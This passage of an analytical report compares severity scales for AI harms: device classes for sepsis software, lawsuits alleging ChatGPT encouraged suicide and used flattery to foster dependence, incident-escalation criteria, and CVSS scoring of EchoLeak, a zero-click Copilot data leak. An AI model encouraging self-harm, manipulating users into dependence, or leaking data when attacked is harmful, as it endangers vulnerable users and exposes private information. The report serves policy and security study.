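The US FDA sorts medical devices into Classes I to III by how much control it needs to be reasonably sure that a device is safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and reports of injuries. Class II devices also need special controls written for that type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must submit evidence on the individual product.

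US law put ImmunoScore in Class III by default because it was a new type of device. Prenosis asked for a lower class through the De Novo process, which exists for such devices. The FDA then considered what could go wrong and whether special controls would be enough, and placed ImmunoScore in Class II.

The order, FDA (2024), names missed sepsis among the dangers. An algorithm failure could put a patient in too low a risk category and lead to "delayed or ineffective treatment". Other listed risks are unnecessary treatment, bias, poor input data and staff relying too much on the score. The FDA decided that it could manage these risks by requiring, among other things:

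- clinical tests on representative patients, with data separate from the training data
- results for different sites and demographic groups
- tests of whether staff can use and interpret the score correctly
- a label stating that nobody should use the score as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis
- a plan for checking performance after sale.

The order created a device type, and the FDA can clear later products under it if it finds them substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's tool this way in 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. The device type covers software that uses advanced algorithms to help predict sepsis, with or without alarms. Epic's model fits that description, so it would most likely be Class II, though Epic would have to show equivalence.

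### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework for medical software in 2014. It sorts software into categories I to IV based on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. Category IV has the greatest potential impact. The FDA's 2026 guidance refers readers to the framework for more on risk categories.

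The table shows the IMDRF category first and then the EU device class that official EU guidance matches to it.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV; Class III | III; Class IIb | II; Class IIa |
| Serious | III; Class IIb | II; Class IIa | I; Class IIa |
| Not serious | II; Class IIa | I; Class IIa | I; Class IIa |

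Sepsis belongs in the critical row, because patients can die without quick and accurate treatment. The column is harder to choose. In the IMDRF's terms, software drives clinical management if it helps with a diagnosis or identifies early signs of a disease. Epic's alerts and ImmunoScore both fit that description, so they would be in category III.

If a hospital were meant to start treatment on the software's output alone, the software would be diagnosing, and the category would rise to IV. If the software only gave doctors background information, the category would fall to II. The category can change even if the patient is equally ill and the software makes the same number of mistakes.

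### Rule 11 of the EU device regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four main classes, which in ascending order are I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information doctors use for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

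On a literal reading, a sepsis tool would be in Class III, because doctors use its output to decide whether to treat a patient, and a wrong decision can lead to death. Under the official guidance, the class is usually lower because it also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. A tool that drives the management of a critical condition is in Class IIb, as the table shows. The guidance is not legally binding, so a maker and the body that checks its product could still disagree about the class.

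Under Rule 11, the class depends on the harm that decisions "may cause", regardless of how often they cause it. For software in a given role, the worst plausible outcome largely determines the class.

The European Commission proposed revising the device rules on December 16, 2025. The revision would relax the classification rules for certain devices, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The proposal had not become law by early December 2026, so the current Rule 11 still applies.

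### Severity and probability under ISO 14971

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer identifies each way its product could hurt someone and estimates the severity of the harm separately from its probability. The standard does not assign device classes.

For a missed sepsis case, the manufacturer would first identify the hazard, a score that is too low. It would then describe how this could endanger a patient, for example if staff saw no alert and waited. The possible harms include organ damage and death. The manufacturer would estimate how often the dangerous situation will arise and how often it will lead to each harm, then compare the resulting risk with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it and estimate again.

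Two hypothetical tools are each used in a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, 500 of which involve sepsis. Tool A misses 60% of sepsis cases and Tool B misses 6%. In both hospitals, one in 10 missed cases leads staff to delay treatment, and one in 20 of those delays causes a death.

| Step | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases a year | 300 | 30 |
| Delayed treatments | 30 | 3 |
| Expected deaths | 1.5 | 0.15 |
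| Probability of death per admission | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Severity | Death | Death |

On one example scale that manufacturers use with the standard, the first probability is "probable" and the second is "occasional". The severity is the same for both tools, but the risk from Tool A is ten times as high. False alarms need a separate estimate, because unnecessary antibiotics and tired, distracted staff cause different harms.

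Unlike the class labels, this method takes account of accuracy, but it depends on the manufacturer's assumptions. The share of missed cases that leads to delay is especially hard to know, because it depends on how closely a hospital's staff watch patients without the software's help. The standard also leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of the law.

### Why poor accuracy need not change the class

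If Tool A and Tool B have the same intended purpose, they would be in the same FDA class, IMDRF category and EU device class, even though one misses ten times as many cases as the other. As with the hiring tool, the class is set before anyone examines the product, and here it also determines how thorough that examination will be.

Accuracy can still determine whether a product reaches the market, because the FDA's order for sepsis software requires performance goals with a clinical justification. The agency could refuse to clear a tool that misses most cases, but the tool would stay in Class II rather than move to Class III. The order sets no minimum sensitivity for the whole device type, and the right figure may differ between tools that monitor every patient and those that help assess suspected cases.

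The FDA can reclassify a type of device based on new evidence, for instance if special controls prove inadequate. But the new class applies to every product of that type, including the more accurate ones.

### How recall classes rate an event

The FDA has a separate scale for recalls of products that are faulty or otherwise break the law. The agency considers whether anyone has been hurt, who is exposed, how serious the harm could be and how likely it is, then assigns the recall to one of three classes. The numbers run in the opposite direction from the device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious.

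Suppose an update makes a cleared sepsis tool ignore new blood results, so that some very ill patients get low scores. The device remains in Class II. The recall could be in any class:

- Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, perhaps because the fault affects many patients and staff have no other warning system.
- Class II if the harm would be temporary or reversible, or if serious harm is only a remote possibility.
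- Class III if harm is unlikely, for instance because the company found the fault before any hospital had used the update with patients.

A sensitivity of 33% would not by itself lead to a recall. A tool that performs as labeled may have no fault to correct, however many cases it misses. The 2021 study would have been stronger grounds for action against a device whose maker had promised the FDA a much higher sensitivity.

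### From a device class to high-risk AI

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act sets two conditions for classifying AI in a medical device as high-risk. The AI must be a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains, and it requires an outside assessment for software in Class IIa or above.

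A sepsis tool in Class IIb or III therefore meets both conditions. The AI Act relies on the Rule 11 classification rather than rating the tool's danger separately. Class I medical software would not be high-risk by this route, because its maker can normally assess it without an outside body.

The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this link for medical devices. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, it made three changes that could affect sepsis software:

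- The Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection.
- A new definition of "safety component" focuses on parts that prevent danger or whose failure creates it. This matters for AI inside a larger device, but a stand-alone sepsis tool is itself the product.
- If a device is also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, its maker follows the assessment procedure in the device rules.

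Medical devices nearly lost their direct link to the AI Act's duties. Annex I has two sections, and the Act's duties apply directly only to products in Section A. For products in Section B, most of those duties must be imposed through the law for that product. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that moving medical devices to Section B would leave them with the high-risk label but without meaningful obligations. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted makers to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) called this "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought".

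*A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules includes the same move to Section B. If lawmakers adopt that part, a sepsis tool could keep its high-risk label while nearly all its requirements came from the device rules. Any software that the revision moved down to Class I would lose the label too, unless its use was on the Act's separate list.

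## A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Sepsis software falls under medical device law because its makers intend it for patients. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people who are thinking about suicide talk to it, and several families allege that its replies contributed to a relative's death. A severity scheme can treat this failure as one death or as a small rate of distress among hundreds of millions of users, and the two ratings often differ.

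### The Raine lawsuit and related cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that spring. They allege that ChatGPT became a suicide coach and isolated Adam from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They are suing partly under strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

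OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can break down in long conversations. It also says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because an automated classifier had underestimated how severe the content was.

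In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs are surviving users who allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or worsened their mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

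The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared that day, it was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share much of the same text. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. The harms they cite include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery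 and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that one of those protections had not worked.

Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Texas sued in October over harmful advice and a design it considers addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

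The Raines' case depends on whether ChatGPT caused a death, while the states' main claims depend on whether OpenAI misled consumers. For the states, a death is evidence that OpenAI's statements about safety were false. Neither kind of lawsuit assigns ChatGPT to a severity class.

### From one death to a rate across all users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By September 2026 it had more than one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the last column assumes they have not changed since.

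| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

For suicidal planning, the calculation is 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000. Adding the three rows would overcount people, because some users appear in more than one. At 800 million users, the total could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to just under 3 million, if they do not overlap at all.

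False positives could also inflate the figures. OpenAI accepts some of them to detect more real cases, and even a small error rate matters when a condition is rare. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of non-suicidal users, that would be about 400,000 people, or a third of the 1.2 million.

These estimates count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received helpful replies. OpenAI reported that an updated model met the company's standards in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations to be difficult, so the 9% failure rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply.

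### The EU AI Act: a notice or a ban

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems contain little that would apply to a general chatbot between the lightest duties and an outright ban. Annex III does not list conversation or emotional support as high-risk uses, so a chatbot is normally in the transparency tier, where the provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI. This disclosure does not prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

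The ban in Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. It covers an AI system that meets three conditions:

- It exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour.
- The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

Adam Raine's age could satisfy part of the first condition, and a death is significant harm. The hardest part would be showing that ChatGPT "exploited" his age, because a model that responds badly to a teenager in crisis may simply be faulty. The case would be stronger with evidence that a company designed its chatbot to make lonely teenagers dependent on it, and the company would not need to have intended the harm.

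The ban is harder to apply to cases involving adults. A lasting mental illness may count as a disability, but a short crisis after a divorce might not. This matters because only two of the eight cases in the original request for coordination involved minors, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

If one person's death met the conditions, the practice could be banned without evidence that it affected anyone else. Distress across a large population could also qualify, because the Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time. But someone would have to show that the system exploited vulnerable people and changed their behaviour, and the percentage of users in distress is not enough to show that.

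A banned practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking the transparency rules. The death could also count as a serious incident.

### Wellness products and medical devices

In the US, whether a mental health chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Congress excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, if the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing the device rules for low-risk general wellness products, such as those for relaxation or stress management.

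Consider three hypothetical products that use the same model and could give the same harmful reply:

| What the maker offers | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A general assistant that answers questions | Not a device |
| An app that helps people relax and manage everyday stress | A wellness product |
| A chatbot that treats depression | A device |

The FDA would assess the risks of the third product before sale, as it did with sepsis software. The first product could have far more suicidal users and still not need that review. If its maker started promoting it as a treatment, it could become a medical device without any change to the model.

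Neither a death nor a high rate of distress would automatically change this status. The government can bring excluded decision-support software back under the device rules, but it cannot do the same for software excluded as a wellness product. The FDA could still act if it found that a maker intended a supposed wellness app to treat an illness.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), enacted in 2025, deals with this failure more directly. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends partly on what a chatbot can do, the law may cover ChatGPT even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

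Since January 2026, operators have needed a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must publish it. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

SB 243 has no severity levels. Someone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A single death can therefore lead to a lawsuit under SB 243, although it is far below the 50-death threshold in SB 53.

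The law also addresses harm across many users by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were suicidal, if the chatbot became better at recognising them, or if the service grew.

### AILuminate's hazard categories

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts about dangerous subjects. Its first full version, released in December 2024, has 12 hazard categories in three groups:

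- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

The benchmark grades a chatbot on a five-grade scale, from "poor" to "excellent", by how often its replies break the rules. It does not rank these hazards, so a reply that encourages suicide and a defamatory reply each count as one violation in the overall grade. A developer could improve that grade by fixing only the defamatory replies, although the results for each category would show that just as many replies still encouraged suicide.

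AILuminate therefore cannot show whether one death is worse than widespread distress. Its first version also tested replies to single prompts, so it could miss failures that appear only in long conversations, where OpenAI found its own safeguards less reliable.

### The CSET and MIT severity scales

The AI Incident Database includes classifications from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's first taxonomy rated each incident as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. An incident that killed a small number of people was severe, and one that killed a large number was critical. A single death would therefore be rated severe, the second-highest level.

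Widespread distress is harder to place on that scale, which rated injuries without deaths as moderate and major disruption to social interests across a region or country as severe. A rater could reasonably choose either rating for a million distressed users, depending on whether the rater saw the distress as many separate injuries or as a disruption to society.

CSET's later taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as a physical injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. Under this distinction, a death is tangible, while distress without a physical effect is normally intangible. The taxonomy does not specify how many cases of distress would equal one death.

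MIT also has an AI incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the database. Its severity ratings are based on the CSET taxonomy but score several kinds of harm separately. Separate scores give more detail than one overall score, but an incident that causes moderate harm of many kinds may not score high on any of them.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found this problem when they tested a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They drew on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety to choose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

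1. Causation: did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a model?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
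5. Harm: did a recognised type of harm occur, and did it reach Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, and "alert" means that they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means that no international response is needed, though the incident may still be serious.

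| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Non-consensual sexual images made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
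| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Signs of a wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversible harm |
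| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversible harm |

The procedure worked best for distinct events with a clear cause. Psychological harm was harder to assess because it developed over many conversations, and nobody could establish whether any single conversation had been decisive. The criterion on patterns let the researchers assess those conversations together.

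Even then, neither the psychological harm nor the sexual images reached Level 4 in any one category, though users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Both incidents scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining those scores, and it is doubtful whether such scores can be added. The main harms were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which did not fit the scale's descriptions of severe harm.

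This makes the two "escalate" results less certain than they look. The procedure requires Level 4 to escalate at the severity step, but the researchers escalated both incidents there because they judged the combined harm severe. Another team could have followed the category scores strictly and reached a different result. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and that ten incidents cannot represent every type of AI risk.

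Their paper also misreports one of OpenAI's figures. It says 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI separately estimates that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The mistake understates the scale of the distress but does not affect the problem with the categories.

### Counting many small harms together

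Aggregation means counting many small, related harms as one larger harm. EU rules on digital disruptions at financial companies already require it when incidents share a root cause, and they measure size in several ways, including whether a disruption affects more than 100,000 clients. Gomez and colleagues criticise the AI Act and SB 53 for instead assessing incidents one at a time.

Aggregation works less well when the harm has no clear beginning or end. Psychological harm from chatbots may occur every day in many countries. If any case triggered an alert, the alert would never stop, but without one the harm might never receive attention. The researchers call this a "standing condition" and propose monitoring it the way banks monitor fraud, by accepting some losses and investigating when they exceed a set limit.

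Under one proposal, companies would first agree on common definitions of harm, then measure it continuously, and finally report sudden spikes, sustained increases or rates above an agreed threshold. Common definitions do not exist yet. OpenAI has estimated the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic has estimated the share of conversations that could seriously weaken a person's independent judgment. Regulators cannot compare or combine the two rates.

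Gomez and colleagues also want severity ratings to reflect who is affected, since the same reply may be more dangerous for a person with psychosis. A monitoring system could do this by tracking teenagers and other vulnerable groups separately. Otherwise, a sharp rise in a small group might barely change the average for all users.

### The problem of setting a baseline

A regulator needs to know the normal rate to detect an abnormal increase. Gomez and Machado acknowledge in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that neither acceptable baselines nor the changes that should trigger a response have been defined.

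A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. A company with 800 million weekly users measures suicidal planning at 0.15% and must alert a regulator if the measured rate reaches 0.18%. Its detector misses some cases, but for simplicity the example ignores false positives.

| Situation | Weekly users | True rate | Cases detected | Measured rate | People affected | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
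| Baseline | 800 million | 0.20% | 75% | 0.15% | 1.6 million | No |
| Better detector | 800 million | 0.20% | 90% | 0.18% | 1.6 million | Yes |
| More distress, worse detector | 800 million | 0.25% | 60% | 0.15% | 2 million | No |
| More users | 1 billion | 0.20% | 75% | 0.15% | 2 million | No |

The regulator gets an alert only when the company improves its detector and nothing else changes, and gets none in the two cases where 400,000 more people are affected. The concern is realistic because OpenAI has warned that changes to its methods may make future figures hard to compare with past ones.

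Some of these problems have practical solutions. The company could run its old and new detectors on the same conversations to see how much of a change comes from the measurement. It could also report the number of people as well as the rate, which would show the effect of a growing user base.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If a chatbot was already harming people when monitoring began, the baseline would include that harm and make it look normal. Even a well-measured increase might have another cause, such as an economic crisis or more people turning to chatbots when they are already distressed.

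A better measure might be how often the chatbot gives a harmful reply to someone who appears suicidal. The company has much more control over this than over its users' distress, and a regulator could set a fixed limit without first estimating a natural rate. OpenAI reported a 65% fall in replies that did not fully meet its standards for conversations about self-harm and suicide. It did not publish the underlying rate for real conversations, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

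Even an accurate rate would not reveal a case like Adam Raine's, because one death would barely change a figure based on a million people. Regulators who monitor rates would still need reports of individual deaths.

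## A security flaw that exposes an assistant's private data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could expose private data the assistant had access to to an outsider. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known software flaws. Microsoft published its record of the flaw in June 2025 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated it 7.5, or "high". AI laws might not classify the flaw at all.

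### The inputs to a CVSS score

Both scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its main result is the base score. FIRST, the association that owns CVSS, limits this score to qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical.

A rater chooses a value for each of eight inputs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the choices that Microsoft and the NVD made for EchoLeak:

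| Input | What the rater judges | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be, from physical contact to anywhere on a network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | None |
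| Scope | Whether the damage goes beyond the security boundary of the flawed component | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker could read | High | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker could alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker could interrupt the service | None | None |

The two raters agreed on six inputs, including everything about how easy the attack would be. They disagreed on scope and integrity.

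### How the same flaw scored 9.3 and 7.5

Version 3.1 assigns a number to each choice. The exploitability score is 8.22 multiplied by the numbers for the first four inputs, according to Inventive HQ's *CVSS v3.1 Calculator*. For EchoLeak, both raters get 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

The other half of the score measures impact. The formula first combines confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) into an impact sub-score (ISS):

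ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

"High" is worth 0.56, "low" 0.22 and "none" 0. The next step depends on scope:

- If scope is unchanged, impact = 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is impact plus exploitability.
- If scope is changed, impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability.

In both cases the score has a maximum of 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

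| Step | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568 | 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56 |
| Impact | 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.717 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 |
| Impact plus exploitability | 8.604 | 7.482 |
| After the scope multiplier | 1.08 × 8.604 = 9.293 | No multiplier |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only its choice on scope, and 8.2 if it had changed only its choice on integrity. Both changes are needed for the flaw to be rated critical.

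The records include no reasons for these choices. Scope is hard to judge for an assistant because it is designed to access other systems. A rater could reasonably choose "changed" if they see Copilot and a company's mailboxes as separate systems, or "unchanged" if they see them as a single service.

The formula is probably not the main problem. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with the closest scores that fully matched experts' recorded opinions. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, far less than the 1.8 points between the two EchoLeak scores. But the experts were CVSS maintainers, so the test shows that the formula reflects their judgment, not whether high-scoring flaws do more damage.

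### Severity without likelihood

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attack is. FIRST stresses that CVSS should not be used alone to measure risk, although many companies use it that way.

Optional "temporal" inputs add some of this information. Microsoft recorded that working attack code for EchoLeak was unproven and that an official fix existed. These two inputs multiply the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, which lowers it from 9.3 to 8.1. The flaw is therefore rated "critical" without the temporal inputs and "high" with them.

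The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a separate assessment three days after Microsoft published the flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation, but rated the technical impact "total" and judged that attackers could automate the attack. FIRST also publishes a daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. The estimate for EchoLeak was about 7% on November 16, 2026, higher than for 94% of flaws.

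A flaw can be rated severe and still be unlikely to be exploited. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), Microsoft gave another Copilot leak the same CVSS inputs as EchoLeak, and therefore the same score of 9.3, but the leak's estimated probability of exploitation was about 0.5%.

### How consistently people use CVSS

Disagreements like the one over EchoLeak are common. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate up to four flaws each. The participants disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for some of the most common types of software flaw.

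Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The share of all ratings that changed could be lower, since a person who scored several flaws may have changed only one. The people who returned were volunteers and may differ from the other participants.

The researchers found that the inconsistency had more to do with CVSS itself than with the raters' experience or knowledge of its documentation. An earlier study of scoring accuracy had left out Scope, partly because even the designers of CVSS struggled to identify the right value. Clearer inputs might therefore do more to fix the problem than better training.

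About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. That view is defensible if a team uses the scores for a first rough sort of thousands of flaws, but less so if a contract sets a much shorter repair deadline for a score of 9.0 than for 8.9.

The survey used conventional software flaws and concentrated on inputs that depend little on where a company installs the software, so it provides less evidence about integrity, the other disputed input for EchoLeak. Experts in the trial had said they could not judge the impact of some flaws without knowing which data was at risk. This problem could be worse for an AI assistant, which might have access to a few public documents at one company and nearly everything at another.

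Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, replaces scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and for any other systems the attack affects. Raters must still decide where one system ends and the next begins. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed EchoLeak's version 4.0 score as pending.

### Microsoft's classes for AI flaws

Microsoft also has its own severity scale, with the levels low, moderate, important and critical. In August 2023, it extended the scale to AI with new categories for flaws that arise specifically from the use of AI (Microsoft, 2023).

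Microsoft classifies attacks that manipulate a model's response by their result and by whether the victim has to do anything. A flaw that lets an attacker take another user's data is critical if the attack needs no click and important if it needs one or more. A flaw that only lets the attacker influence what the model writes has no severity class. EchoLeak exposed data without any action by the user, so it is critical on this scale.

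The scale has no formula, and neither scope nor integrity can lower the class of a leak that needs no click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) describes another Copilot leak, to which Microsoft assigned the same eight CVSS inputs that the NVD assigned to EchoLeak. This second leak scored 7.5, or "high", but Microsoft still classed it as critical.

Other parts of the scale depend on how sensitive the information is:

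| What the attacker can do through the model | Class if the information is confidential | Class if it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Critical | Low |
| Reconstruct records from the training data | Important | Low |
| Recover another user's input | Important | Low |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low |

These classes make distinctions that CVSS lacks. They reflect Microsoft's interests as well as its users', since Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as critical but recovering a user's confidential input as only important.

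Microsoft lists harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating, though content that encourages self-harm, treats demographic groups unfairly or gives dangerous information about weapons can be "in scope" for an investigation. A chatbot that encourages suicide and a biased hiring tool would therefore have no level on this scale, while a one-click data leak is "important". Microsoft describes this as an emerging area and invites reports that could help it improve the list, so it may have left these harms unrated because they are difficult to rate.

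The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has proposed a score for part of this gap. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the score would rate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The criteria include how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

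The number of known flaws has risen, but Microsoft said in May 2026 that it was not changing its "bug bar", the criteria it uses to rate flaws and decide which need a fix (Microsoft, 2026).

### The OWASP score for AI agents

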